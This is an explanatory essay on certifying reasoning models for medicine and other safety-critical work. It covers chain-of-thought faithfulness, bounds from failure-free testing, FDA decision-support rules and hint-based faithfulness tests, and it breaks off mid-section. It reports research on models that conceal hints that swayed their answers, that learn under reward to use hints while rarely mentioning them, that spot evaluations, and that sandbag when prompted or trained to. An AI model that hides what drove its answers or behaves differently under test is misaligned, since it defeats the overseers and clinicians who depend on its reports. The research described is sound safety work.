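# Auditing and certifying the reasoning of AI systems in safety-critical uses

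## What reasoning models write down, and what checking their answers can show

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all sell such models. People deciding whether a reasoning model may help to diagnose patients, fly aircraft or drive cars can judge it by its answers alone, a method called input-output validation. They can also ask for the written steps and treat them as a record of why the model gave each answer. Whether the steps are a reliable record depends a good deal on how they are produced.

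### How a chain of thought arises

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The same loop produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the chain of thought is just the part that comes first. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives its length as anything from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

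The stretch does real work. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which caps how many operations it can do in sequence before it must emit a token. Once a token is on the page, every later pass can read it, so a computation too long for one pass can continue across many. Anthropic's *Thinking*, also written for developers, has a small example, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The steps run 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, which gives 21. The 147 from the first line is an input to the second. (A large network might manage numbers this small without writing anything. With longer problems that gets harder.)

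Much of the skill of writing useful steps comes from reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, a program compares each final answer with the key, and the training algorithm makes every token of the successful attempts a little more probable. For one attempt the update is

change in weights ∝ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(tokenₜ | all earlier text)

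where R is the reward (say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), b is the average reward over the attempts, π is the probability that the model gave to the token, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that token likelier. R depends only on the final answer. The same factor therefore multiplies every token in the attempt, whether the token belongs to the decisive step, to a false statement that happened to do no harm, or to a remark with no bearing on anything. Over many problems the useful steps gain, because they turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But no term rewards the text for describing what the network did. Developers add other rewards in practice, for readable language for example, and readable is still some way from accurate.

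A model's written reasoning can carry the computation behind its answer, but it can also misreport that computation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use a distinction that Scott Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025 between chain of thought as computation and chain of thought as rationalization. In a rationalization, the network has in effect determined its answer in its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) before writing a derivation of it. A rationalization may instead omit something that influenced the answer, as in experiments where a planted hint changes the answer but the written steps do not mention it. One trace can easily contain both computation and rationalization, and a reader cannot tell them apart from the words alone.

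### What an examiner gets to see

Li and colleagues sort the material an examiner might receive into four tiers, from closest to the computation to furthest from it. The first tier is the model's activations. The second is the raw trace, which is the chain of thought as the model generated it. The third is the processed trace, usually a summary that a provider releases in place of the raw one. The fourth is the explanation that an interface or report presents to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information and introduce distortions. For example, a summary may omit the hedging and backtracking that a reader would need to judge how firm a conclusion was, and may make the argument look more coherent than it was.

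Customers of the leading hosted models mostly get a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that a different model writes the summaries. Its models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward return no reasoning text by default, so customers must request it. The response also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that only Anthropic can read. According to the edition of its guide that covers GPT-5.5, OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens and offers a summary to customers who opt in. *Gemini thinking*, which covers Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar arrangement, with a summary on request and an encrypted signature.

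DeepSeek's V4 models, by contrast, return the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, to return the raw text by default, but says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer it for now. An examiner who has a model's weights can also record its activations, as Li and colleagues did with DeepSeek-14B.

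*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared four vendors of hosted models and found none that lets customers monitor internal activations, the innermost tier, through its programming interface. It also lists Anthropic as returning raw chains of thought on request, but Anthropic's own documentation contradicts this and is the better guide. An outside examiner with ordinary customer access to Claude therefore reads one model's summary of another model's reasoning text. If the summary does not match Claude's behaviour, the error could lie in either model's output.

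### Faithfulness, monitorability and soundness

Three properties of a chain of thought matter to an examiner, and people often run them together.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects the computation that produced the output. Li and colleagues set a demanding test for a single step, requiring that the activations encode its content and that this encoding causally contribute to the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which a given reader, human or machine, can detect a stated property of the model's behaviour from what that reader is shown. Li and colleagues require the reader to beat a baseline on unseen cases, so a claim of monitorability is incomplete unless the reader and the property are specified. A written argument is sound if its steps are true and support the conclusion, regardless of the computation that produced it.

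A model can give the correct answer without applying the correct rule. Suppose a hospital uses a model to propose doses of a drug, and the rule is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. A child weighs 18 kg, and the child's record also shows last month's dose, 180 mg. The model proposes the correct dose, 180 mg, but its internal computation copied the figure from last month's entry and did not use the child's weight.

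Suppose a model recommends 180 mg for an 18 kg child by copying last month's dose. If its chain of thought reads "10 mg/kg × 18 kg = 180 mg", the reasoning is sound but unfaithful, because the network didn't do that multiplication. A pharmacist can confirm the dose but can't tell from the text that the model copied it. If the text instead reads "last month's dose was 180 mg and doses stay the same, so 180 mg", it is faithful and lets the pharmacist see the copying, but the argument is bad because the dose should rise as the child grows. If the network had multiplied, and had recorded this correctly somewhere in forty pages of private abbreviations, the text would be faithful and sound but useless to the pharmacist, though a program built for the notation might read it easily.

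The copying causes an error the next month, when the child weighs 20 kg and the right dose is 200 mg, but the model still proposes 180 mg. An examiner who had tested the model only on children whose weight had not changed would have found no errors.

Model judges can accept unsound reasoning. Li and colleagues gave models code to inspect for security flaws, then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. In one case the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's false claim that null characters inside a string would make the length function return too small a value, causing a later copy to overflow the allocated memory. The length and copying functions all stop at the same null character, so the memory is sufficient. Over 59 held-out tasks, the jury's labels for DeepSeek-14B exactly matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas labelling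 every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across the three models it assessed, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

Two humans who labelled the DeepSeek-14B analyses agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the task is hard for people as well. The jurors were GPT-5.4 and two smaller or older models, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to judge better. In a second study, a monitor correctly identified whether a false appeal to authority had swayed each of 22 answers. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so detection in that study did not require a reasoning trace.

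### What a clean run of tests proves

Given these difficulties, an auditor could ignore the written reasoning and count right and wrong answers. This has the great advantage that the auditor can calculate how strong the evidence is.

Suppose each use of a system fails with the same unknown probability p, and that uses are independent of one another. The chance that n uses in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. An examiner who has seen such a run wants to know which values of p it rules out. By convention, a value is out if a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time under it, so the boundary lies where

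(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass the same test less than one time in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on how reliable the system was likely to be before testing.

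To support a claim of at most one failure per thousand uses, the examiner needs n = 3/0.001, or 3,000 trials with no failures (the exact equation gives 2,995). A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials. A hospital or a car maker can run that many trials.

For a system that runs continuously, let λ be the failure rate per hour. The chance of T clean hours is e^(−λT), and the same steps lead to T ≈ 3/λ. At one failure per billion hours, roughly the target for catastrophic failures in airliners, T is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than three centuries. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use a weaker standard, that n clean hours give about even odds of another n, so they get 115,000 years for the same target, which is still too long to test.

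Even the modest case of 3,000 trials depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby list several. The examiner must draw the tests at random from the situations the system will face in use, in the proportions in which they will occur. The test rig must reproduce the real environment. The oracle (whatever decides between pass and fail) must be correct, and the future must resemble the past.

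The oracle deserves more attention than it usually gets when the outputs are pages of prose. If it catches only a fraction d of the failures, the chance of recording one on any trial is dp, and the bound loosens to 3/(dn). If the oracle were as lenient as the jury in the security study, and only a verdict of "incorrect" counted as a failure, d would be 4/34 and the 3,000 trials needed would rise to about 25,500. The bound also assumes that trials are independent, which is easily violated. Reasoning models draw their tokens at random, so one question can yield a thousand different traces, but those runs test far less than a thousand different patients would.

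More testing does not help with inputs unlike those tested, because the 3/n bound covers only the population that the examiner sampled. For language models, the edges of a population are hard to see. In the invented hospital, a child who has gained two kilograms is at the edge. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' speed and quality on many tasks. On one complex managerial task, though, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it.

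A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues report two relevant findings from other groups. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, distinguished transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use with an AUC of 0.83, meaning that, given one of each, it would rank the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Humans reached 0.92. In the second, researchers prompted or trained language models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. Neither finding shows a model behaving differently in a safety test for a medical or driving product without being prompted or trained to. But the calculation assumes that p is the same in testing and in use, and this assumption also needs defending if a model can tell the two apart. A longer run of tests without failures would tighten the bound only on behaviour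 under test.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers of conventional systems avoid an infeasible amount of testing by studying the design. If that study makes the engineers 95% confident that the system contains no faults, then n hours without failure justify expecting another 10n. They can start with a small fleet and use each year of safe operation to support the next. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand machine learning systems this well, because their behaviour comes from training on examples, and would rather surround the model with simpler components that can catch its errors. A chain of thought is appealing partly because it seems to provide some of the missing knowledge.

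### The case for approving on outputs

*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that regulators should focus on validation rather than explanation, which means establishing that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. It sorts systems by whether their outputs are valid and whether anyone can explain them. It considers a validated diagnostic tool reasonable to use even if nobody can explain it, but treats a system that explains itself well and lacks validation as provisional and unsuitable for high-stakes work. The paper also cites research in which explanations raised people's trust in wrong recommendations. The jury that accepted the overflow story fits this worry well, because it had a written argument that could persuade it.

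Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's mechanism is useful, but call it a fallacy to make approval depend on it. They argue that such evidence is unnecessary where someone can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where a deployment lacks a defined scope, monitoring or a way to withdraw it. They compare this to how hospitals treat surgeons. A hospital requires evidence of competence in a defined role, monitors outcomes and keeps the power to revoke permission to practise, but doesn't require a theory of the surgeon's cognition. They also cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazards detectable in a model's internal representations and its output behaviour, so being able to detect hazards internally did not by itself produce safer answers.

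The proposed standard is much stricter than passing a benchmark. Approval would cover one use in one domain, never a model in general, and would require six things: coverage of the domain, a way to verify outputs, monitoring, a named accountable party, a route of appeal, and triggers for revocation. Each would score 0 or 1, and the lowest score would decide the result, so excellent test results could not make up for having no monitoring.

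The argument is strongest when someone can check every output at the moment of use. A pharmacist who recomputes each dose does not need a bound on the model's failure rate, because safety then relies on the recomputation, which is simple and well understood. The 3/n calculation and the faithfulness of the trace matter little in that case.

Where nobody can check each output in time, the position depends on test coverage. It assumes that the cases tested resemble the cases to come, that someone can tell when a case falls outside the approved use, and that monitoring finds failures before they do too much harm. Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring domain coverage by the share of logged queries that fall inside the declared scope. That share is useful to know, but it gives little indication of how densely the scope itself was tested. They favour approving narrow uses because capability is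 uneven across neighbouring tasks, but if so, it may also be uneven within a narrow use. The surgeon comparison has a similar gap, since examiners have long experience of how human competence in one operation carries over to the next but little experience of how a model's does. On monitoring, Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of the documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of performance after release.

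Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel concede part of this. They warn against using validation as an excuse for opacity, and they leave open how far anyone can assess validity in systems that keep changing. But the gaps in coverage do not show that reading the steps is better. To show that, an examiner with the chain of thought would have to predict failures on untested inputs better than one with only the answers, both from candid traces and from traces like the one that multiplied 10 by 18.

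## Medical diagnosis: correct answers supported by faulty reasons

Doctors were grading the reasons language models gave for their diagnoses before reasoning models went on sale. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. The 207 test questions came from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which readers see a medical picture and choose among several diagnoses or findings.

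GPT-4V was not a reasoning model, and it wrote out steps because the prompt asked for three sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning to an answer. Nine physicians first answered the questions in their own specialties. They then marked each section of GPT-4V's response as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's official explanation in front of them.

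GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory (the difference was not statistically significant) and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of these correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%, and some had flaws in more than one section. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease.

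Some of these flaws may be slight, since "partially correct" covered descriptions that missed only minor details. When a second physician regraded 34 cases, the two graders agreed least about the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47), where most of the flaws were. On the other hand, physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, so weaker graders may have missed some. A third of the AI's correct answers had a flaw somewhere in the supporting reasons. The study's biggest gap is that nobody graded the physicians' own reasons, so we can't tell whether doctors do better.

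The accuracy figure also varies between tests. The review *Advancing medical imaging with language models* describes another test of GPT-4V, on 936 cases from the same quiz, in which the model scored 61% and human respondents scored 49%.

### A right diagnosis and the next patient

One of GPT-4V's correct answers with flawed reasoning concerned light-near dissociation, in which a pupil narrows when the patient looks at something close but hardly reacts to light. GPT-4V gave no sound reason for ruling out an Argyll Robertson pupil, which shows the same dissociation and is a classic sign of syphilis in the nervous system.

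Two invented cases show this kind of flaw. The first patient is a 30-year-old woman with a tonic pupil, which is usually harmless. One of her pupils is large, barely reacts to light, and narrows slowly when she looks at something near. A model writes that she has a tonic pupil because the pupil responds to near vision but not to light, and only a tonic pupil does this. The diagnosis is right, but the reasoning is wrong because other conditions also cause this finding. The pupil's size and slow movement were better evidence.

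The second patient is a man of 55 with two small, irregular pupils and the same dissociation. The model's written rule gives "tonic pupil" again. He goes home without a blood test for syphilis, which penicillin could have treated.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If 2 in 100 test patients with the dissociation have syphilis and the rest have tonic pupils, the rule scores 98%. In a clinic where 30 in 100 have syphilis, it scores 70%. An examiner who sees only the answers from the first set would think the model is excellent. Reading the reasoning steps as well would let the examiner spot the rule and test it on another patient with syphilis.

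The model might still diagnose the man correctly, because it may have used the size of the pupil without writing it down. The examiner can find out by giving it his case. A faulty step can therefore suggest useful test cases even though it may not be a faithful record of the computation. Jin and colleagues did not run such follow-up cases, so we can't tell from their flaw rate how many of the flaws predict a wrong diagnosis.

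### How experts grade newer models

Studies of reasoning models report very different error rates depending on whether graders count reasoning traces that contain an error or individual incorrect steps. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning traces. The same survey reports that, for most leading models, about 90% of reasoning steps agree with established medical knowledge.

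These two figures are less contradictory than they look. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a trace of 11 steps contains at least one wrong step with probability

1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69

The figures come from different studies, so this is only an illustration. But a standard for acceptable reasoning would have to specify whether to count bad steps or traces with at least one bad step, and how much a bad step matters.

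*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) sensibly grades each inference on whether it is clinically defensible given the evidence at that point, since diagnosis seldom allows strict proof. A response scores 3 out of 5 if it has one or two questionable inferences but its main conclusion still holds, and 1 if an error invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment. The tonic pupil case shows a problem with this scoring, because the false rule left the first patient's diagnosis intact and would harm only the second patient.

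Omissions seem to be more common than false statements. *Reasoning4Sciences* puts the completeness of medical reasoning at 70–80%. In *MedGuideX* (2026), GPT-5 reproduced 50.78% of the important steps clinicians had written for a set of cases, while a much smaller model trained on clinical guidelines reproduced 62.77%. A language model did that scoring, and a missing step may only mean that GPT-5 took another valid route. Image reading still looks weak. In *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), experts scored the reasoning of two image-reading models at about 0.96 for relevance but only 0.75 for correctness.

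Some results are much better. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a pilot study on low-back pain, the median ratings for the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were all "competent" or "proficient". *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 90.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly and that most of its wrong answers were clinically reasonable alternatives. DeepSeek R1 scored 86.4%. It wrote longer chains of thought, but they did not improve its accuracy, and its errors included circular logic and failures to consider other diagnoses.

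Models with similar accuracy can also get very different grades for reasoning. *Punching Above Its Weight* compared DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on questions about pancreatic cancer. The two had the same median score for accuracy, but graders gave full marks for reasoning to 75% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 5% of o1's. The graders may have been comparing DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning with a summary of o1's, so we can't safely conclude that o1 reasoned worse.

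### Whether explanations name what changed the answer

Those grades all concern soundness or completeness. To test faithfulness, researchers can take a detail that the explanation cites, delete it from the question, and ask again. If the answer stays the same, they count that detail as having had no effect.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six mostly small or open models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Deleting a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer only 23.3% of the time, and less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions, and about 10% of the cited steps changed the answer.

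Both papers treat low scores as a sign that explanations are often rationalizations, but redundant evidence can also produce low scores, which is a serious problem for the test. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a typical ECG and a raised level of the blood marker troponin, and any two of these are enough to diagnose a heart attack. A model that uses all three will give the same answer whichever one the researcher deletes, so it scores zero out of three even though its explanation is faithful. Wrong answers probably come more often from close calls, where a small change can alter the answer. Correct answers would then score lower even if faithfulness were the same, and Bolla and colleagues did find lower scores on easier questions.

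Chance can also change a model's answer. When OpenBioLLM, one of the six models, received the identical question ten times, its answer consistency was only 0.73. If the deletion runs were equally random, much of its 0.28 score could be noise. In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, GPT-4o-mini cites DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Neither term appears in the printed case description, so there was little to delete, yet the answer changed in both deletion runs and the method counted both terms as causal.

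Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. However, the correction rate for ChatGPT-5 is based on only eight wrong answers, and average accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The result is therefore weak evidence that the cited steps did not contribute to the answers.

For their other main result, they added a hint to each question, a line naming one option as correct. When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had been right 86% to 92% of the time without the hint. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of these cases.

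In a hospital, the hint might be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. A doctor would read an argument for that diagnosis and have no way to tell that the letter had prompted it. This result is also limited, because the researchers detected mentions with a text-matching program, which could miss subtle ones, and tested explanations the models wrote on request, which may not match the hidden raw traces. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming a hint. Even so, a doctor who wants to know what influenced the recommendation needs to know about the letter.

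Consulting a second model doesn't clearly help. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. I would not read much into the 8.8% figure, because repeated runs of a single model overlapped by only about 3% to 13%.

### When the law asks for a reviewable basis

In the United States, whether a clinician can check a program's reasons partly determines how the law treats it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

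- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG waveform.
- It works with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

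The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, legally non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026. Under the first criterion, a product that diagnoses patients from scans or photographs is a device, however good its reasons are. GPT-4V did this in the quiz. A model that works from the text of a patient's record could qualify for the exclusion.

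For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the developer describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how it built and validated the algorithm, including the results of clinical studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing data. FDA says software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. It worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that FDA supports this worry with a single paper from 2004.

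The 2026 revision kept the four criteria, which are set by statute, but relaxed how FDA applies them. The 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, also read the revision as asking for less detailed disclosure. Developers can summarise their general approach at a level that suits the user, and FDA wants them to avoid overloading users with information. The revision also moved the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion.

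It is unclear whether a chain of thought could satisfy that criterion. At a town hall in March 2026, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a large language model may meet it if the software sufficiently enables independent review. He also said that FDA has no specific recommendations on what usability testing would demonstrate this.

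A chain of thought could help with the part of the guidance that calls for showing how the logic applied to the patient, for example by matching entries in the record to criteria in a clinical guideline. It can't replace the validation results. A long raw trace could conflict with the advice on information overload, and a summary might leave out what mattered.

It is harder to say what "basis" means. It could mean the evidence and argument that support the recommendation, or whatever actually led the software to its output. Under the first reading, a doctor could check the cited guideline and the patient's test results, and an unfaithful trace might still be good enough, as it was for the pharmacist who recomputed the dose. FDA's examples support both readings. One product for follow-up after mammograms fails partly because the clinician can't learn which key variables influenced its recommendations,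 which seems to require faithfulness. A product that ranks treatments for depression fails because it withholds the full study reports and doesn't identify the studies closest to the patient, which better references would fix.

On the first reading, there is a reasonable case for a chain of thought with links to its sources, together with published validation results. On the second, the unmentioned hints are a serious problem. On either reading, a careful doctor would miss some influences. *The AI Black Box* (2025), a commentary from Massachusetts General Hospital, points out that explanations may look appropriate in each case while recommendations across many patients vary with insurance status or postcode.

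### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Someone who prefers to approve models on their results can reply that medicine doesn't demand this much of drugs. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it stabilises mood. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before John Vane and his colleagues worked out how it reduces pain and inflammation in 1971. Regulators approve drugs mainly because controlled trials show that they help patients. On this view, also requiring an explanation of a diagnostic model's computation is a double standard.

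This is a good argument for running trials but a much weaker one for relying on exam scores, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients and none of the studies above does that for a model. A drug trial's results also apply to later patients partly because the drug stays the same. If a vendor changes a model after its trial, someone has to decide how much of the evidence still applies.

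Doctors also know a lot about drugs whose main effect they can't explain, such as lithium. They know that the kidneys remove lithium from the body, so they can predict that kidney disease or certain diuretics will raise its level in the blood, and they measure that level. This lets them identify patients at risk before anyone is harmed. The equivalent for a diagnostic model would be knowing which findings its answers depend on, which is the kind of knowledge the examiner lacked in the case of the two pupils. Unlike a drug, a diagnostic model can also give a fluent argument for its answer that may be false.

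US law already allows for a model that nobody can explain. Software that fails the fourth criterion is regulated as a device rather than banned, and its developer can then offer trial results as evidence. The comparison with lithium supports that route, but it doesn't justify exempting a model from device regulation just because its explanation is persuasive.

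## Hinted questions: testing whether a model reports what changed its answer

It is hard to check a model's explanation without knowing what influenced its answer. If a model recommends penicillin, an examiner can read its written steps but has no independent record of what led to the recommendation. Researchers can identify one influence by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the answer follows it. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The medical study in which models adopted wrong options named in a hint used a version of this test.

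### How the test works

The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say C. The researcher then asks the same question with an added line claiming that a professor favours another option, say B. If the model doesn't switch to B, the researcher sets the case aside. If it does, the case counts as influenced, and a person or a program checks whether the second chain of thought mentions the professor. The score is the share of influenced cases in which the professor is mentioned.

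Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions with four options each:

| Answer after the hint | Questions | Chains that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 640 | not scored |
| The hinted option | 240 | 72 |
| One of the other two options | 120 | not scored |

The simple score is 72/240, or 30%. But some of the 240 answers would have changed to the hinted option even without the hint, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. The software draws tokens at random, and adding an irrelevant sentence can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

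The 120 answers that went elsewhere give a rough idea of how many. The hint didn't point to those two options, so chance presumably sent about 60 answers to each. If chance sent 60 to the hinted option as well, the hint itself moved only 180, and an honest chain could report an influence only in those:

corrected score = 72 / (240 − 120/2) = 72/180 = 40%

This assumes that random changes are equally likely to land on any option and that all 72 mentions came from answers the hint changed, neither of which will be exactly true. A strong hint also draws some answers that would otherwise have changed at random to one of the other two options, so the 120 may understate the noise. Asking the unhinted question twice gives a cleaner estimate. The correction matters most for weak hints. If 70 answers had moved to the hinted option and 120 elsewhere, nearly all of the 70 could be noise.

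### Anthropic's study of reasoning models

The test dates from 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions whose correct answers all had the same letter. The models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one suite of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) altered the chain of thought rather than the question, by cutting it short, adding errors and rewording it.

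Chen and colleagues at Anthropic brought the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They took questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and added six types of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later reused the six types with more explicit wording:

- Sycophancy: a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is B.
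- Consistency: the model chose B in an earlier conversation.
- Visual pattern: the hinted option always appears in the same position.
- Metadata: a tag attached to the question gives B as the answer key.
- Grader hacking: the automatic grader expects B. Chen and colleagues conveyed this through a snippet of Python code, and Young used plain English.
- Unethical information: someone got B from the answer key without authorisation.

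Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so an examiner in this study would have been wrong to take a long, detailed derivation as a sign of openness.

Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding correct outcomes in reinforcement learning made the chains more faithful, but the gains were modest and levelled off. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing hinted answers that were wrong. The model learned to use the hints, but its chains mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had no incentive to mention the hints. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone who plans to catch bad habits by reading the chain of thought, because training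 created a habit that the chains rarely mentioned.

### Newer models, and who does the counting

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download), using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, 69.7% of the chains acknowledged the hint. The rate was lowest for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, at 39.7%, and highest for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, at 89.9%. Model size explained almost none of the difference. Models that wrote longer chains were no more or less likely to acknowledge hints, but this comparison between models doesn't test Chen and colleagues' finding about the length of chains that don't mention the hint.

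These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Barez and colleagues cite a third study, by Chua and Evans, in which it mentioned hints 59% of the time. Young suggests three reasons for the gap with Anthropic's figure: his hints were more explicit, the hosted copy of DeepSeek-R1 may have changed, and the two studies measured acknowledgement differently.

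The choice of classifier alone can change a score by almost 13 percentage points. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper by Young, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A program that searched for telltale phrases found acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also judged the chains that the search had not matched, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%, because it was told to judge whether the chain actually relied on the hint. A chain that says "the professor prefers B, but let me check" and then derives B from scratch passes the phrase search but may well fail with Claude.

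The scoring method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the phrase search with the panel (98.9%) and seventh under Claude (68.3%). Young's conclusion that models acknowledge social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, least often also depends on the method. Claude found acknowledgement in 53.9% of the professor cases, the second-lowest rate among five types of hint, but the other method found it in 97.3%, the highest. A certifier who set a pass mark, such as 80%, would also have to specify the hints and the judge for the mark to mean much.

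Young also searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though the prompt asked only for one answer, and a short reply leaves little room to mention the hint. Either way, someone who sees only the reply misses most of the mentions in the chain of thought.

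### Hints that arrive through a tool

In these studies, the hint is usually in the user's message. A hospital's model would more likely encounter a misleading referral letter when looking up the patient's record, so the letter would arrive as a software tool's output. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested whether the hint's location makes a difference.

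The researchers wrote 100 scenarios with two opposing sides, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave the model a clue about which side the user favours. The clue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer those views. Each clue appeared with identical wording in the user's message and in a tool's output. The researchers required the chain of thought to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, so a mention of the clue was not enough.

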